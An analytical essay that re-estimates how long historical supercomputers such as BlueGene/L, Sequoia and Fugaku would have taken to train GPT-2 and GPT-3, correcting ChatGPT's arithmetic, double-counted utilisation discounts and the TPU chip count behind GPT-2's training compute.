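A reader of dynomight's post soon asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, when a supercomputer could first have trained GPT-3 within a few months, and published the conversation. ChatGPT first answered that this required several exaFLOP/s and therefore a machine from the early 2020s. But it had estimated GPT-3's training compute at 10²³ FLOP, which requires only 0.013 EFLOP/s over 90 days. When the reader asked about Sequoia, the fastest machine of June 2012, ChatGPT calculated 57.5 days. The reader concluded that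 training GPT-3 had been feasible in 2012 and that there had been a lot of unused computing power at the time.

ChatGPT then produced a table for the fastest machine of each year. It described all the speeds as LINPACK results, but two of them are theoretical peaks. The last column below shows recalculated values for six of the rows, assuming 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, 30% of each machine's 64-bit peak and no breakdowns.

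| Machine and year | Speed ChatGPT used, in PFLOP/s | Type of speed | ChatGPT's time in days | Recalculated time in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueGene/L, 2005 | 0.281 | LINPACK | 4,125 | 33,100 |
| BlueGene/L, 2006 | 0.367 | Peak | 3,154 | 33,100 |
| Roadrunner, 2008 | 1.026 | LINPACK | 1,128 | 8,830 |
| K computer, 2011 | 10.51 | LINPACK | 110 | 1,080 |
| Sequoia, 2012 | 20.13 | Peak | 57.5 | 604 |
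| Tianhe-2, 2013 | 33.86 | LINPACK | 34 | 221 |

Sequoia's time rises from 2 to 20 months. Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine with a peak of 54.9 PFLOP/s, would have needed about seven months. Tianhe-2 and Roadrunner had accelerators that ran up to twice as fast with 32-bit numbers, so their times could be as little as half those in the last column. On these figures, training GPT-3 became feasible on the world's fastest machine a year or two later than the reader thought, and only if the owner was willing to dedicate the machine to it for several months.

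The largest error is in the times for GPT-4, for which the reader suggested 10²⁵ FLOP. ChatGPT gave 4.12 × 10⁸ days on the 2005 machine, which is 1,000 times too high. The correct result is 412,000 days, or about 1,130 years. ChatGPT's own table for GPT-3 was enough to catch the error, since it gave 4,125 days for a hundredth of the work. The "several exaFLOP/s" in the first answer was too high by a factor of at least 150.

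ChatGPT estimated GPT-3's training compute at 10²³ FLOP by multiplying GPT-2's by 100, because GPT-3 has over 100 times as many parameters. This is too low by a factor of 3.15 because it doesn't account for GPT-3's longer training text. Ignoring utilisation shortened the estimated times by another factor of 2.1 to 3.3, depending on the row.

Mixing peaks with LINPACK results caused the smallest errors, a factor of 1.31 for BlueGene/L in 2006 and 1.23 for Sequoia. However, it created a false trend in which BlueGene/L appears to get 31% faster in 2006, although nobody enlarged the machine that year.

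Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering data, puts GPT-3's training at 3,640 petaFLOP-days, or "a few days on a top 8 supercomputer". A petaFLOP-day is the work a machine does in a day at one PFLOP/s, so the total is 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Finishing in five days would require 728 PFLOP/s. Fugaku, which became the fastest machine in the ranking shortly after OpenAI published GPT-3, reached 442 PFLOP/s on LINPACK and would have needed about eight days at that speed. The eighth machine on the list would have needed far longer. Jones may have had 16-bit speeds in mind. He notes that such figures rest on the "huge assumption" that a program uses every FLOP the hardware can supply.

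A forum commenter, writing when Fugaku led the ranking, was more careful about which speed to use. The commenter estimated that Fugaku would take around 6,000 days to train a model with 100 trillion parameters, which would require 1,000 times as much computation as GPT-3. The estimate used Fugaku's 16-bit peak of about 2 EFLOP/s, which is the appropriate kind of speed for this calculation, and assumed 30% utilisation.

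This estimate gets the amount of compute wrong. The writer cites a rule from Kaplan and colleagues that ten times the compute suits a model five times as large. By that rule, a model 500 times the size of GPT-3 needs about 7,300 times the compute, and the training time becomes 130 years. In 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* found that training text should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. The model would then need 250,000 times GPT-3's compute, which would take Fugaku over 4,000 years using the same hardware figures.

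### Discounting the same loss twice

Someone who learns that real training runs reach about 30% utilisation may want to correct dynomight's estimate by multiplying the speed by 0.3:

280.6 TFLOP/s × 0.3 = 84 TFLOP/s, or 137 days

Applying 30% utilisation to the LINPACK result overestimates the training time, because utilisation is a share of the theoretical peak. The LINPACK result already reflects time lost inside the chips and on the network, and the 30% allows for the same losses, so they are counted twice. Applying the 30% to the peak gives 105 days.

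The error is a factor of 1.3 for BlueGene/L and almost 2 for Aurora, calculated by dividing peak performance by the LINPACK result. On recent machines the two figures may be for different number formats, in which case the ratio means very little.

An estimate can start from LINPACK speed if the discount is also a share of LINPACK speed. For BlueGene/L, 30% of peak equals 39% of the LINPACK result. Bell's rule that large applications run at a quarter to a half of LINPACK speed is such a discount, and applying it to peak speed would overestimate performance.

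An estimate can also count availability twice. Meta's OPT-175B run averaged 19% of peak over its calendar time. That figure already includes the days lost to failures, so an estimate that uses it shouldn't have a separate factor for breakdowns.

Double discounts can also enter through the training compute. One figure in circulation for GPT-2 is 28 petaFLOP-days, or 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. This is almost exactly what 32 TPU v3 chips would do in a week at peak speed, so it measures the hardware's capacity, and the training run must have used only part of that. Dividing the figure by BlueGene/L's speed at 30% utilisation overstates the old machine's training time, because the figure includes operations that the TPUs never performed.

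Sevilla and colleagues' 2.5 × 10²¹ may have the same origin, since it differs by only about 5%.

### How many chips trained GPT-2?

In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a more detailed account of the hardware. Willison (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, which at $8 per hour for each TPU cost about $43,000. Google Cloud's *TPU v3* lists a 16-bit peak of 123 TFLOP/s per chip, so the most the hardware could have done is:

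32 chips × 123 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 604,800 seconds = 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

At 30–40% utilisation, the run would have done 0.7 to 1 × 10²¹ FLOP. This seems to confirm dynomight's round number.

The price of $8 an hour was for four chips, not one. Data Center Knowledge's *You Can Now Rent an Entire AI Supercomputer from Google Cloud* reported that a 32-core slice of a TPU v3 system cost $32 an hour, or $1 per core, so $8 paid for eight cores. TechTarget reported that each of Google's Cloud TPU devices contained four chips and eight cores. If OpenAI used 32 devices at $8 an hour each, it used 128 chips.

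Reports from 2019 fit this reading. Synced (2019) repeated a report in The Register that OpenAI had used 256 TPU v3 cores at $256 an hour, which matches both the core count and the hourly price of 32 devices.

The change from 256 to 32 also appears in *Ask HN*, where sharemywin asked what it would cost to replicate GPT-2 and a reply quoted two earlier comments. The first multiplied $8 by 256 TPUs to get $2,048 an hour. The second corrected this to "32 TPUv3s, to be more precise" and calculated $43,000 for a week. The correction divides by eight, the number of cores in a device. Converting cores to chips would have required dividing by two.

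Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* cites two sources for its figures, a 2019 Reddit thread and the description of GPT-2 on the Hugging Face website. Marissa supplied that description for the Hugging Face team in *Add model card*. It lists "32 TPUv3 chips" and 168 hours, and credits a Reddit post by one of GPT-2's developers. The figure's appearance in several places therefore adds no independent support for it. At some point, someone probably changed "TPUs" to "chips".

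With 128 chips, the hardware could have done up to 9.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in a week, or 2.9 to 3.8 × 10²¹ at 30–40% utilisation.

Counting operations gives a similar answer. bkkaggle (2020), in *Part 1*, a blog post about training a small version of GPT-2, states that OpenAI's full schedule was 800,000 updates. If the largest model followed the same schedule, then:

- **Tokens:** 800,000 updates × 524,288 tokens = 419 billion, or about 42 passes over GPT-2's 40 GB of text, which comes to roughly 10 billion tokens.
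- **Training compute:** 6 × 1.542 billion × 419 billion = 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Doing this in a week would require 41% utilisation on 128 chips, which is quite ordinary, but 163% on 32 chips, which is impossible. Either the largest model had a much shorter schedule or OpenAI used more than 32 chips.

This isn't proof, because bkkaggle doesn't explain where the 800,000 comes from and was writing about a model with 124 million parameters. The duration is also uncertain. If the run took two days, as dynomight's internet sources believed, 128 chips would have done only 0.8 to 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

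An independent replication does little to settle whether OpenAI used 32 devices or 32 chips. According to *Addendum*, the replicator's own account, training a copy of the largest GPT-2 took around a week, with interruptions, on a TPU v3 system with 512 cores, which was "actually more powerful than the machine OpenAI used". That system had twice as many chips as a 32-device machine and eight times as many as a 32-chip machine, so the remark is consistent with either.

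The best single estimate is about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, three times dynomight's. The price, the reports of 256 cores and the number of updates all support this figure. The only evidence against it is the word "chips" in one chain of repeated claims.

### How Epoch AI expresses its uncertainty

Epoch AI attaches one of three labels to each entry in its database. Each stands for a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time:

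| Label | Range around the estimate | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A factor of 3 either way | Developers reported the hardware and time, and only utilisation is an assumption |
| Likely | A factor of 10 either way | Some important detail is ambiguous |
| Speculative | A factor of 31 either way | Hardware and training time are themselves guesses |

The label covers training compute, parameter count and training data size, and reflects the least certain of the three. Epoch AI regards utilisation as a small problem because a typical range of 30–50% fits easily within a factor of 3.

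An estimate that takes "32 TPU v3 chips for 168 hours" at face value could be called confident under these rules. At 40% utilisation it would be 9.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, with a range from 3.2 × 10²⁰ to 2.9 × 10²¹. The figure for 128 chips at the same utilisation, 3.8 × 10²¹, lies outside that range. A confidence range based on uncertain utilisation does not account for counting the wrong unit.

In an example in its documentation, Epoch AI converts "128 TPUv3 instances for two days" into 256 chip-days, which treats each instance as a single chip. If an instance were one of Google's four-chip devices, the total would be 1,024 chip-days.

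The label "Likely" suits GPT-2 better. Epoch AI gives it to MedBERT, a medical language model, because MedBERT's developers didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's special matrix circuits, which could change the result by a factor of 4. GPT-2's chip count is uncertain by the same factor. But a factor of ten either way around 3 × 10²¹ FLOP would reach 3 × 10²², three times what 128 chips could do in a week at full peak, so the theoretical peak is useful here as a ceiling on the training compute.

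### Revising the BlueGene/L estimate

Most of the errors above would have been easier to avoid if the estimates had recorded their inputs more fully. A revision can follow four steps:

1. **Record what each number measures.** For a speed, this means peak, LINPACK or training speed, plus the number format. For hardware, it means cores, chips, devices or whole machines.
2. **Replace a factor when better evidence arrives.** Multiplying the old result by a new discount risks counting a loss twice.
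3. **Carry a low and a high value for every input through to the result.** This shows which input is worth investigating further.
4. **Date the change, state the reason and keep the old value.** Someone who comes across "41 days" can then see which version it belongs to.

The table applies these steps to GPT-2 on BlueGene/L. The last column shows how the training time changes when one input varies across its range and the other two stay at their revised values.

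| Input | dynomight, 2023 | Revised, December 2026 | Range | Training time across the range, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute in FLOP | 10²¹ | 3 × 10²¹ | 0.7–4.8 × 10²¹ | 92–631 |
| Utilisation | 76% (LINPACK) | 30% | 20–50% | 237–591 |
| Availability | 100% | 80% | 70–95% | 332–451 |

The range for training compute is based on 32 TPU chips at 30% utilisation at the low end and 128 chips at 50% at the high end. The low end of the range for BlueGene/L's utilisation allows for a team with poor software, and the high end is slightly below the 56% that the electron simulation Qbox reportedly sustained on the machine. The availability range is a judgement based on modern runs such as Beam's, which had 77% availability overall and 92% near the end.

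With the revised values, the training time is:

3 × 10²¹ FLOP / (367 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.30 × 0.80) = 3.4 × 10⁷ seconds, or 394 days

That is 9.6 times dynomight's figure. The larger training compute accounts for a factor of 3, the lower speed for 2.5 and breakdowns for 1.25.

The three inputs are unlikely to all be at their worst or best values together. If they vary independently, their uncertainties can be combined by taking the logarithm of each ratio, squaring these, adding them up and taking the square root. This gives a range of about 80 to 740 days, which isn't a strict confidence interval because the limits on each input are judgements.

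Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from training compute, mainly because the chip count is unconfirmed. If someone at OpenAI confirmed that the run used 128 chips for a week, the range would narrow to about 230 to 740 days. If the run used 32 chips, the best estimate would be around 120 days, with a range of 65 to 200. A better figure for BlueGene/L's utilisation would narrow the range much less.

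Comparing the machines' peak performance gives an estimate that doesn't require GPT-2's training compute. Together, 128 TPU v3 chips have a peak of 15.7 PFLOP/s, 43 times BlueGene/L's. If both machines achieved the same share of peak and lost the same share of time to failures, BlueGene/L would take 43 weeks, or 300 days, to do what the TPUs did in one week. The result depends only on the ratio between the two machines' utilisations, not on their individual values. For 32 chips, the same method gives 75 days.

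### What the longer time changes

dynomight used the estimate to argue that people in 2005 could have built something like GPT-2 if they had known it would work. A run of 13 months makes this less plausible without ruling it out. dynomight puts the price of BlueGene/L at $290 million. Over an assumed working life of five years, that is about $160,000 a day, so the run would have used up about $63 million worth of the machine, compared with $6.5 million for 41 days.

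The fastest supercomputers were improving quickly, and under the same assumptions Roadrunner would have needed about 105 days in 2008. The revision therefore moves the date at which GPT-2 became practical on the world's fastest machine by about three years.

All these figures are for one successful run. A commenter in sharemywin's thread suggested multiplying GPT-2's cost by 10 or even 100 to allow for trial runs. On BlueGene/L, a factor of 10 would bring the total time to 11 years. A team could do most of its trials on smaller models, but in 2005 nobody could have known the right settings in advance.

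Knowing today's training methods would change the estimated training time far more than any correction to the hardware speed. Karpathy trained a model that slightly beats GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests, in about three hours on eight H100 chips. The chips' combined 16-bit peak is 7.9 PFLOP/s, or 22 times BlueGene/L's peak. At equal utilisation, BlueGene/L could do the same arithmetic in under three days. However, the model differs from GPT-2 and was trained on a modern, filtered text collection that nobody had in 2005.

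The chip count affects this comparison too. Karpathy estimates that the cost has fallen about 600-fold since 2019. If OpenAI used 128 chips, a factor of about 110 comes from better algorithms, data and software, which reduced the hardware capacity needed, and the remaining factor of 5 comes from cheaper hardware. If $8 had been the price of a single chip, the factors would be about 27 and 21, and cheaper hardware would seem to have contributed almost as much as the other improvements.
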